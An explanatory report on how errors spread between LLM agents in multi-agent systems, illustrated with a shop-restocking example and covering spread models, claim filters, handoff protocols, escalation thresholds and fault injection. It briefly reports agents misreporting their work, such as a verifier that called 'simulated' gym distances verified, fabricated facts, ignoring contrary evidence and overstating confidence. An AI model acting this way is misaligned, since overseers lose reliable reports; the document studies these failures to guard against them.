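Relying on stated confidence made the agents less accurate in three of the seven safety set-ups. When a faulty agent was at the centre of a star network, its neighbours could copy only from it, and accuracy fell from 17% to 4%. The method works only if agents state right answers with more confidence than wrong ones, and the number of agents on each side hardly matters. For example, if three stock agents report 400 with a confidence of 0.90 and a fourth reports 250 with 0.95, the group settles on 250.

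*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes the method for relying on faulty agents to report their confidence honestly, and has the receiving agent compute the confidence instead. This protects against agents that exaggerate their confidence, but the receiver may be prone to the same errors as the sender. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt a source's error more readily when it matches an answer they already find plausible.

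Accidental faults raise a simpler problem. An agent that has read the northern table correctly has good reason to be confident in its figure of 250, but that confidence reflects only how well it read the table. The table may still be out of date or cover only part of the shop.

Confidence did slightly better in Kota's test, where it only adjusted the weight of each vote. It changed the outcome for 8 of the 1,189 questions, 7 of them for the better, but a gain that small could be due to chance.

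### When to look again

Asking another agent is useful when the agents have the facts but may have reasoned badly from them, for example about whether a supplier's email accepts a cancellation. The extra agent should preferably use a different model and read the email itself, not the first agent's summary. It should answer before seeing the others' answers. When Kota let his agents read each other's reasoning and vote again, accuracy fell to 76.1%. He attributes this to confident agents persuading others to accept a false claim.

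Comparing independent answers can also show where a check is needed. Kota's agents agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine voters with independent errors would almost never all be wrong.

A dispute about the stock calls for a new observation. A third stock agent adds no information about the warehouse if it only reads the first two reports. Querying the database would help, but ordinary software could run that query for both warehouses at once. The right check depends on the suspected error. If an agent may have misread the table, reading it again is enough. If the database itself may be wrong, perhaps because nobody recorded a delivery, every query will return the same wrong figure and somebody has to count the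 shelves. As with lost evidence, the new reading should also be sent by a route that the original fault doesn't affect.

If nobody can check in time, the purchasing agent should pass on both figures with their sources and reading times. A single figure of 325 would hide the conflict from whoever approves the order.

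## How one agent's error spreads to the others

Suppose the shop's restocking takes five steps. One agent counts the stock, and others forecast sales, work out the quantity, place the order and book storage space. If each agent is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the others' mistakes, all five are right 77% of the time:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

With 20 such steps the figure is 36%. Now suppose a check after each step catches and corrects four errors in five. Only 1% of steps then leave an error behind, and the five steps succeed together 95% of the time:

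(1 − 0.05 × 0.2)⁵ = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

Real mistakes are rarely independent, because some tasks are hard for every agent. If all five agents failed on exactly the same 5% of tasks, the chain would succeed 95% of the time without any checks. But models share many errors, so a checker built on a model like the worker's tends to miss the worker's mistakes. If it caught only one error in five, the chain would succeed 82% of the time.

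The arithmetic also holds only if no later agent repairs an error it receives. If each agent corrected one in five of the wrong inputs that reached it, the five steps would end correctly 85% of the time without any separate checks, and the success rate of a very long chain would level off at about 80% instead of falling towards zero.

### Why agents accept wrong input

Two reports from the Gradient Institute, both written with support from the Australian government, explain why repair is often rare. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, look at groups of agents run by one organisation. They argue that agents which are safe one by one can be unsafe together, because a weakness in one agent can pass through the group and grow as others reinforce it. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues tie such cascades to conditions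 that a developer can look for in advance:

- Free-text handoffs, in which a wrong figure can easily look valid.
- Agents that share a model, and with it the same blind spots.
- No check against the overall task. The storage agent confirms that it booked space for 750 units, and nobody asks whether the shop needs 750.
- Conformity. Training makes models agreeable towards users, and in a group they can drift towards whatever the other agents seem to believe. Each agent that moves makes the belief look better supported.

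An agent that receives a task from another agent also tends to assume that somebody authorised it.

The 2026 report uses an invented travel request to illustrate the problem. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The handoff contains no false statement, but the booking agent guesses the missing details, and its order looks as well founded as any other.

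Both reports describe risks, but neither measures how much each condition contributes. Reid and colleagues cite one measurement, by Barrak, of a group with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that group, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

### What failed runs look like

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from teams answering general research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure, and then for every point where an agent reused the wrong information.

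Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and an agent then acted on it. The median error passed through five hops between its origin and the visible failure, with a range of two to eight. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the origins, and fabricated facts or results for 26%. In ten runs, the error was in the first handoff, where a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task.

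In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In nearly half of those, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared. Agents acted on it in seven runs. In 41 runs it was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

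Noticing a problem didn't help much. An agent, a tool or a checking step raised an alarm in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually with a new plan or another attempt. No response fully removed the wrong information. A new plan would change the next action but keep the belief that had caused the problem, and the agents fell back into the same loop in a different form.

These figures show that most failed runs contained enough information for someone to notice the error. They don't show that agents ignore contradicting evidence nine times out of ten, because the sample excludes every run in which an agent used such evidence and recovered. Claude, a language model, annotated the records, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of its agreement with human readers on them.

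In 59% of 88 runs, Claude placed the origin of the error at most one step away from the one that older human labels identified as deciding the failure. In 37 runs, Claude placed the origin earlier than the human label, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. People had often marked the later step where that assumption caused damage.

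Some of the wrong answers did not come from an agent. A separate text search of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialist agents, found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25.

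One remedy in the 2026 Gradient Institute report is to save the agents' state at intervals and return to the last good version. In Claude's judgment, restoring an agent's state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. Nobody reran the tasks to test this.

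### A model of how errors spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error spreads between agents, using a model much like those for epidemics. The model follows one false claim, such as "the shop has 250 units". An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, so an order for 750 units based on that figure counts even if it never mentions the 250.

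Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. The model has two parameters:

- β, the adoption probability, is the chance that one message from an agent that holds the claim leads a reader to adopt it.
- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, for example because it checks a source.

The probability for the next round is:

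s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × s_j(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers the case where agent i already held the claim and kept it. The second covers the case where it didn't hold the claim and adopted it from at least one of those agents. If β is 0.5 and an agent that doesn't hold the claim reads two agents that do, the chance that neither message leads it to adopt the claim is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.75.

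When few agents hold the claim, the equation becomes nearly linear, and the claim multiplies by about 1 − δ + β × ρ(A) in each round. It grows if that factor is above 1, which gives the condition:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the long-run average factor by which the number of possible message routes grows each round. If five agents all read each other, each message has four readers, so the number of routes quadruples every round and ρ(A) is 4. In a star with four workers, the supervisor's messages reach four readers, but a worker's message reaches only the supervisor. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two rounds, which is an average factor of 2 per round, so ρ(A) is 2.

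With β at 0.3 and δ at 0.2, a claim in the first group would initially double every round, since 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2. With β at 0.04, it would die out.

### Testing the growth condition

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology and chose the β and δ that best matched the average curve. The values of ρ(A) below follow from the links they list for each group.

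| Topology | ρ(A) | β | δ | Condition predicts growth? | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| Everybody reads everybody | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | Yes | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | No | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | Depends on the links drawn | 0.85 | 0.02 | Yes, with any link back | 82.3% |

The condition makes the wrong prediction for the one-way chain. Each agent reads only the one before it, and the researchers count no links that skip a position or run from an agent to itself. All routes therefore end at the fifth agent, so ρ(A) is 0 and the condition predicts no growth for any β. But 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword.

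The mathematics is correct, but it describes the long run. In a one-way chain nothing reinfects the first agent, so in the model the claim eventually fades. With δ at 0.005, the first agent would take about 140 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped the codeword, but the codeword needs only four handoffs to reach the end of the chain. A restocking run would finish and place its order long before the claim faded. Counting each agent's own earlier messages as a link would raise ρ(A) to 1 and reverse the prediction, but the equation already covers an agent's memory in its first term.

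The condition also separates the other groups poorly. The fitted δ was close to zero everywhere, so any group with at least one loop of messages meets the condition. A developer using the condition to choose a topology would pick the one-way chain, where the codeword still reached almost every agent. Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

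The fitted curves are close to the observed ones, typically 3 to 7 percentage points off, but each fit used two adjustable parameters to match four data points. The fit also starts every agent at the same adoption level, so it ignores where the codeword entered. β is meant to describe the agents, while A describes the topology, so β should be similar across topologies. But it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92, possibly because an agent with four messages to read is less likely to repeat something from any particular one.

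A codeword is also a meaningless tag, neither true nor false, so repeating it is not a mistake and an agent has no grounds to reject it. This may be why the recovery rates are so low.

In a second experiment, which used something closer to a real error, Xie and colleagues put an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. They tested groups of three or four agents built on six frameworks. Every agent ended up relying on the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. Having a reviewer in the group did not reliably stop the spread. The notice moved along chains one agent at a time, but it reached everyone within three steps in groups with a shared conversation. The notice had a strong start because instructions carry more weight than an ordinary message.

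### Which structure resists errors best

In a star layout, the infection rate depended on where the error started. When the outdated notice began with the supervisor, the rate was 100% in both frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested. When it began with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in one and 9.7% in the other. A single infected agent in a group of four would give a rate of 25%, so in many of these runs the notice probably didn't appear even in that worker's own output. A supervisor calls on workers selectively, and an error can't spread from a worker that is never called.

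In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared how much faulty agents damaged the finished work under different structures. They used two methods to put mistakes into an agent's responses, and tested six systems on four kinds of task. Performance fell least, by 5.5%, in the hierarchical structure, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures.

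Later studies rank the structures differently. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with damaged messages, the hierarchical topology did as badly as the sequential one, and the flat topology did far better. MAS-FIRE found that designs with feedback loops did better than linear ones.

Much of the disagreement over whether extra links between agents help comes from what went wrong in each test. Zhou and colleagues mostly damaged or withheld correct messages, so a second route delivered an intact copy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an agent made the mistakes itself, so a second route from that agent would only have spread them to more agents. Xie and colleagues counted how many agents adopted a claim, and in their model extra links can only raise that number.

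Systems with the same label can also differ. Huang and colleagues' hierarchy has two lower agents who can question each other, while Zhou and colleagues' has a supervisor and one worker, with no other agent to notice a fault. Performance also depends on how much the task needs the affected agent, so a faulty helper may do little harm in a system where a faulty supervisor would make the whole task fail. A ranking of structures is therefore useful only when it is reported with the kind of fault and where it enters the system.

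Huang and colleagues also tested two additions. Challenger lets every agent dispute what the others produce, and Inspector is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages in transit. In the best case, these recovered 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. The researchers had planted those errors, so the tests don't show how well Inspector would correct errors that its own model tends to make.

### When errors shrink

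Agents further down a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote its own version. They split the answers into single claims and scored how far each departed from reference facts, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. A program compared each claim with the references, and a language model also judged it.

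In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. To see how, the researchers followed individual claims from each agent to the next:

| What became of the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still wrong | 21.3% |
| Still wrong, but closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| Removed | 11.4% |
| Worse than before | 7.3% |
| Correct at first, then distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
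| Changed into a different claim | 1.6% |

Corrections outnumbered amplified errors by almost five to one. But factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the same chains, because the agents also dropped or damaged correct statements. A chain can end with fewer false claims partly because it makes fewer claims. A single agent that could look up documents had a higher error score (0.352) than the chain but the best accuracy of all the methods (0.815).

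Part of the improvement comes from the order of the models. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain to the last digit, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The drop in score therefore reflects both revision and the switch to a different model.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tried the three models in all six orders, which helps separate the effect of revision from the effect of which model comes last. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 as the first agent and scored 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it came last. Revision seems to account for somewhat more than half of the drop, and the choice of the last model for the rest.

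Repair was possible because the models had learned about the topics in training and could compare an earlier agent's claim with what they knew. The error scores were lowest on photosynthesis and DNA, and highest on black holes and the Roman Empire. The purchasing agent can't learn from training how many units are in the warehouse, so it can repair a wrong stock report only by comparing it with other evidence.

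### Stopping a false claim between agents

Since agents seldom make such comparisons on their own, Xie and colleagues put them into software that intercepts every message between agents. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the software has already confirmed. It marks the claim as supported, contradicted or uncertain.
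3. The software forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag or checks them against a knowledge base, depending on the setting.
4. If any claim is contradicted, the software holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it leaves the claim out and lets the rest through.

The record also shows where each claim came from and which agents passed it on, so a developer can trace a wrong order back to its source.

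The tests planted one false claim per run, sometimes worded to sound authoritative. The table shows how often the final result was usable and free of the claim, averaged over three frameworks, and what each such result cost:

| Protection | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Filter, tags uncertain claims | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
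| Filter, checks uncertain claims from central agents | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Filter, checks all uncertain claims | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

The filter setting that uses the fewest tokens provides most of the benefit. Checking every uncertain claim adds five percentage points but nearly triples token use. Another filter in the comparison judged whole messages and replaced any that looked unsafe. It kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% were usable because the replaced messages also contained what the next agent needed.

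Xie and colleagues then removed parts of their filter to see which ones mattered. Without any protection, 2.2% of results were free of the false claim. When the software still checked claims but no longer held back messages, 3.1% were free of it, and the runs used almost five times as many tokens as unprotected ones. As in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, finding an error helped little when the wrong information kept circulating.

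In a star network built on LangGraph, the fitted adoption probability β also fell, from 0.42 to 0.07 with the cheapest setting, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. The growth condition still predicted growth in the protected group because the fitted δ was zero. Here too, β predicted the outcome better than the condition did.

These results come from deliberately planted claims on tasks where Xie and colleagues had built a knowledge base to check against. Accidental errors may be harder to recognise, and many workplaces have no such reference for most of what agents tell each other, though the warehouse database can serve as one for stock figures.

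The record of confirmed claims can go stale like any other stored data. Suppose the software has confirmed that the shop has 400 units, and a wholesale customer then buys 250. The stock agent's next report, of 150 units, contradicts the record. Unless the software retires confirmed claims when they expire, it will send the correct report back to the stock agent and ask for a rewrite.

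## Choosing between continuing, checking and stopping

When a filter holds back a doubtful stock report, the purchasing agent still has to choose whether to order anyway, look for a better figure or wait. The right choice depends on how likely the report is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do. The agent can judge that likelihood only if the report includes enough information about where it came from.

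### What a handoff must carry

The message "300 units on hand" gives the receiver nothing to check. The faults in the earlier sections call for five additions:

- Source: the system that supplied the figure, so that the receiver can query it too.
- Time of observation: when the agent read the source, which may be long before it sent the message.
- Version: the state of the source at that moment, so that software can detect a later change.
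- Coverage: what the report includes, and what it should include but doesn't.
- Outcome: whether the sender finished the job, failed, or doesn't know.

The stock agent could write "300 units, from the warehouse table, version 8812, read at 9:00. Covers warehouses 1 to 3 of 4. Warehouse 4 did not respond." Even a simple program could then detect that 300 is not the total. The coverage details matter most because messages with missing parts caused most of the silent failures in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

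A report also has to distinguish zero from unknown. If warehouse 4 doesn't respond and the stock agent lists it with 0 units, the total looks complete. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) has a similar rule for resources, which are files and other data that a server lets an application read. If a resource doesn't exist, the server must return an error rather than an empty result, which could also mean that the resource exists but has no content.

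### What MCP and A2A leave to the developer

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and A2A's version 1.0 became final in March. The table compares the fields in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) with those in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A.

| The receiver needs | MCP tool results | A2A results |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Server's name, which need not be unique; no required field for the data's source | Free-form notes only |
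| Time of observation | Optional time of the content's last change | Time at which the agent recorded the task's status |
| Version of the data | No field | No field |
| Coverage | Optional output format, which can require certain fields | A marker for the last piece of a result sent in parts |
| Outcome | Result type and error flag | Nine task states |

Both protocols describe the state of the work better than the state of the data. A2A's timestamp can also make data look newer than it is, because a task may finish long after the agent read its source.

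MCP's result type "complete" is also easy to misread. Every ordinary result has this type, even when the tool has refused the call, and only a separate error flag shows the refusal. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long-running calls, has the same problem. A task counts as "completed" even if its result has the error flag set, and "failed" covers only errors in the protocol exchange itself. A program that reads only the task's status would therefore mistake a refused order for a placed one. Older servers send no result type, and the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to treat their results as "complete".

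The new version also drops the option to resume a broken web connection. If the connection fails during a call, the client has to resend the call under a new request ID, so an order needs its own idempotency key.

A2A tasks can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and they can pause to wait for input or authentication. There is also an "unspecified" state, which Google Cloud's reference describes as unknown or indeterminate. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that this state exists because the data format needs a zero value, so developers shouldn't rely on it to report an order whose confirmation was lost. Ghumare also points out that A2A hides the other agent's tools, memory and plan. A receiver can't tell where a figure came from unless the sender includes the source.

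MCP protects resources against stale data better than it protects tool results. When an application reads a resource, the server must state in the `ttlMs` field how long the copy may be treated as fresh, and it can also send notices of changes. A tool result, such as a stock figure, has neither a freshness limit nor change notices unless the developer adds them. The Tasks extension also has a `ttlMs` field, but it sets how long the server keeps the task.

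Developers can add the missing items through MCP's output format or A2A's free-form notes. The sender and receiver must then agree on field names, and software must reject reports that lack those fields. MCP requires a server to follow any output format it declares, but only recommends that clients check the output against it.

### Six possible responses

Suppose the report covers three of four warehouses and gives 300 units, against a forecast of 1,000. The purchasing agent has six choices:

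| Choice | What the agent does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Orders 700 units | The gap can hardly change the result |
| Proceed and declare the gap | Orders 500 and reports that warehouse 4 is missing | Part of the order is right whatever the missing figure is |
| Fetch again | Queries warehouse 4 | The source is reachable |
| Use a fallback | Uses yesterday's figure for warehouse 4 and labels it as old | The source is down and an older figure is close enough |
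| Stop | Orders nothing and gives the reason | Waiting costs little |
| Ask a person | Asks the warehouse manager | Only a person can find out or decide |

The order for 500 units is based on the assumption that warehouse 4 never holds more than 200, which means the shop has at most 500 units and needs at least 500 more. The fallback figure needs a label because every later agent would otherwise take it for a fresh one.

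### A threshold for acting

A simple rule covers the choice between acting and stopping. Let p be the probability that the input is sound, G the gain from acting if it is, and H the harm from acting if it isn't. If stopping gains and loses nothing, acting is worth this much on average:

p × G − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when p × (G + H) > H, so the agent should act when:

p > H / (G + H)

Suppose the order earns the shop $200 if the stock figure is correct and costs it $1,800 if it isn't. The threshold is 1,800/2,000, or 0.9. At p = 0.85, the order would make money 85% of the time, but the shop would still lose an average of $100 per order.

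Stopping often costs money too. If the shop would lose S dollars by running out of stock, the threshold falls to (H − S)/(G + H). If S is $300, the agent should order once p exceeds 0.75.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a model with accurate probabilities should hand a decision to a person when p is below 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of the person's time and c_w is the cost of a wrong action. In the shop, a wrong order is $2,000 worse than a right one, because the shop loses $1,800 instead of gaining $200. If asking costs $30 and the person always knows the answer, the threshold is 1 − 30/2,000, or 0.985. Below that, the agent should ask rather than stop, because $30 is less than the $200 it would give up by stopping. If asking costs the whole $200, the threshold is 0.9 again.

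The same calculation applies to fetching the data again, if the new reading is reliable. The earlier rule for re-reading stale data is this calculation with p falling as the data ages.

### How reversibility changes the threshold

An action that the shop can undo has a smaller H. With G still at $200, the threshold depends on the supplier's terms:

| If the order is wrong | H | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
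| The supplier takes nothing back | $1,800 | 0.90 |
| The supplier takes the goods back for $300 | $300 | 0.60 |
| The shop can cancel within a day for $50 | $50 | 0.20 |

The last line assumes that somebody notices the mistake within a day. If the shop notices only half of its wrong orders in time, H is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $1,800 = $925, and the threshold rises to 0.82. Nobody has a reason to look for a silent failure, so an undo option helps little without a planned check before the deadline. H also has to include the cost of what other agents do in the meantime, such as booking storage space for the wrong quantity.

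### Can an agent estimate p?

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the reports given a probability of 90% are sound. Studies of agents' predictions about their own success give little reason to trust their estimates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' estimates of their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. With the $300 return fee, such an agent would clear the threshold of 0.6 and lose an average of $190 per order.

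*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, where 0 is perfect. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may do better.

Software could correct consistent overconfidence, for example by using 60% when an agent's records show that its "90%" claims were right 60% of the time. But this helps only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed finished data analyses and estimated how often a repeat with other reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual frequencies when the data contained a real effect, and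 0.18 when it didn't. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 out of 100, so the agent seems to have hedged.

More information doesn't necessarily help an agent judge its own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs instead of assessing the work.

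Training can improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. After each attempt, each step received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the attempt fails, a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.19, and a confidence of 0.2 gets 0.96. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of success. In simulated household tasks, the training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

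The trained agent mostly learned which tasks were hard. From the first step it could recognise tasks it would fail, but was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In tests on recorded runs, a predictor using only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the agent's confidence in two of three environments. A purchasing agent with the same limits might learn that restocking from a certain supplier often goes wrong, without noticing that this morning's report is incomplete.

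*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats when to ask as a calculation that the agent repeats while it works. The agent hands over when continuing has a higher expected loss than asking. Shaikh derives a limit on the extra loss from bad decisions, which depends on calibration. He concludes that better calibration helps more than a smarter program for choosing which model gets a task. The worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong, because it never asks.

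All these studies concern an agent's own work or the work it reviews, while the shop needs the probability that an upstream report is sound. The shop's records may be a better guide than the agent's opinion. Suppose 100 of the last 1,000 stock reports were unsound, and a program that checks the warehouse list and the total would have caught 80 of them without rejecting any sound ones. Of the 920 reports that pass, 900 are sound, so p for a report that passes is 97.8%. But the shop has to find out afterwards which reports were unsound, and it will overestimate p if it misses some.

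### Circuit breakers

If a source keeps failing, repeating the calculation for every call wastes time. The circuit breaker mentioned earlier, which pauses calls to a failing service, has three states:

1. Closed. Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
2. Open. After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker rejects every call at once without contacting the service.
3. Half-open. After a pause, perhaps a minute, it lets one call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If not, it opens again.

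Pausing calls to a failing service gives it time to recover and ends loops in which an agent keeps rewording a call that can't succeed. The agent should receive a message such as "stock service unavailable, next attempt at 10:05" so it can choose a fallback or stop.

A breaker that reacts only to error codes won't catch data that is readable but wrong. If the stock service leaves out warehouse 4 and reports success, the breaker counts a success every time and may even reset its count of earlier failures. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* describes such cases, for example when another team changes the format of its data. Every service responds and monitoring looks healthy, but the workflow delivers wrong or incomplete results.

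Choosing which errors a circuit breaker should count is also hard. In MCP's Tasks extension, a breaker that counted only failed tasks would miss refusals that carry the error flag. If it counted every error flag, it would also count an agent's own mistakes, such as a date in the wrong format. One agent's mistakes could then cut off a working tool for all the others.

A breaker can also count a report as a failure if its content fails a check, for example because a warehouse is missing or the figure is too old. The trial call must then pass the same check before the breaker closes. A strict check will sometimes block correct data. If the breaker treats any fall of more than half as an error, a wholesale order that cuts the stock from 400 to 150 will trip it.

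### Checks in fixed code or in the model

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that ordinary code should control the order of the work, because a program runs a required check every time. A model picks each step by sampling from probabilities, so the instruction "check the stock report before ordering" makes the check likely but doesn't guarantee it. Small chances of skipping a step add up over a long run, and a stronger model reduces them but doesn't eliminate them. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks within 15 steps. The public leaderboard listed 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. The two systems may differ in other ways, and the tasks didn't test whether agents catch bad input, so the result is stronger evidence for the overall design than for code-based checks.

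Fixed code checks only what somebody thought to specify. Suppose a stock report lists all four warehouses, has a recent time and a total that adds up, and ends with the remark "warehouse 4 counted in boxes". It passes every check, but the total is wrong because it mixes units. A model could read the remark and question the total. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better controller for open-ended work with no known structure.

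A model's judgment also has weaknesses. The models that Advani tested tended to accept confident wording as proof of success. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents sometimes acknowledged contrary evidence but continued anyway. The same model may accept a report in one run and reject it in another.

With the design by Qi and colleagues, code can decide when a check runs and what happens as a result, while the model answers a narrow question, such as whether any remark in the report changes the total. The model can still answer wrongly, but it can't skip the check or place an order after answering that the report is unsound.

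For an order that the shop can't undo, the program could require both the code's checks and the model's approval. If the code misses 40% of unsound reports, the model misses 50%, and their errors are independent, only 20% get past both. But if the code wrongly stops 5% of sound reports and the model 10%, together they stop 14.5% of sound reports.

### What caution costs

Suppose the shop applies both checks to 1,000 orders, 50 of which rest on unsound reports. The checks stop 40 of those 50 and about 138 of the other 950, so more than three quarters of the stops are needless. Asking a person to review all 178 stopped orders costs $5,340, at $30 each. A careful reviewer would prevent 40 wrong orders, each $2,000 worse for the shop than a right one, for a net saving of about $74,700.

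The value of an approval step depends on the reviewer's attention, and a reviewer who has seen three harmless cases for every real one may start to approve by habit. In this invented example, if the reviewer catches only 4 of the 40 real cases, the saving drops to $2,660. Cancelling all 178 orders without review would do much better, because it avoids $72,000 in harm and gives up only $27,600 in gains.

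Following MCP's guidance could produce many confirmation requests. It recommends that people always be able to deny a tool call and that applications ask users to confirm operations. If a shop's agents make 500 calls a day and each prompt takes ten seconds to read, a person would spend 83 minutes a day on prompts, most of them for harmless queries. Reserving prompts for actions with a high threshold would leave more time for each. Reid and colleagues warn that the work of oversight can exceed people's capacity to intervene.

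Caution can also slightly lower an agent's success rate. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the average success rate across five models and five benchmarks was 28.6% with the simplest method of reporting uncertainty, and 27.8% and 27.0% with two more elaborate methods. The needless questions that He and colleagues counted are an additional drawback.

A company can measure such costs in its own work. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, counts the correct decisions that a system needlessly sends to a person for review, and calculates the cost of review as time spent multiplied by the hourly wage. The shop could use the same method to find out whether a stricter check pays for itself.

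Besides adding to the reviewer's wage bill, waiting for an answer can lead to repeated work. By default, a call in A2A returns only when the task ends or needs input, and Ghumare warns that long jobs can time out. An agent that waits silently for the warehouse manager may therefore appear to have failed, and the orchestrator may start the job again. The agent can avoid this by putting the task in the "input required" state, which makes the call return and lets the orchestrator see what the task is waiting for.

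The agent may not get an answer before the supplier stops taking orders for the day. Its question should therefore include a deadline and a default, such as "Warehouse 4 is missing from the count. I will order 500 units at 16:45 unless you tell me otherwise." The default should be an action that passes the threshold without an answer, such as ordering the 500 units that the shop needs in any case.

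## Testing by deliberately introducing faults

Fault injection means introducing a fault on purpose and recording what the system does. A shop can use it to check whether its agents follow their rules about when to stop or ask, for example when a warehouse is missing from the stock report. Waiting for that to happen on its own is slow, and a silent failure may go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues point out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them in a live system.

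Engineers first injected faults into hardware and operating systems. Chaos engineering extends the method to large services while customers are using them. Netflix made the practice well known with the Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in its production systems to check that the rest kept working. A shop testing a purchasing agent is better off starting with a copy of the system and a simulated supplier, because a fault injected into the live agent could make it buy real goods.

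### Checking every possible run

Researchers injected faults into multi-agent systems long before language models could act as agents. In *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009) combined the method with model checking, in which a program examines every state that a mathematical model of a system can reach to determine whether a stated property holds. Their agents were simple programs with a fixed list of states and rules.

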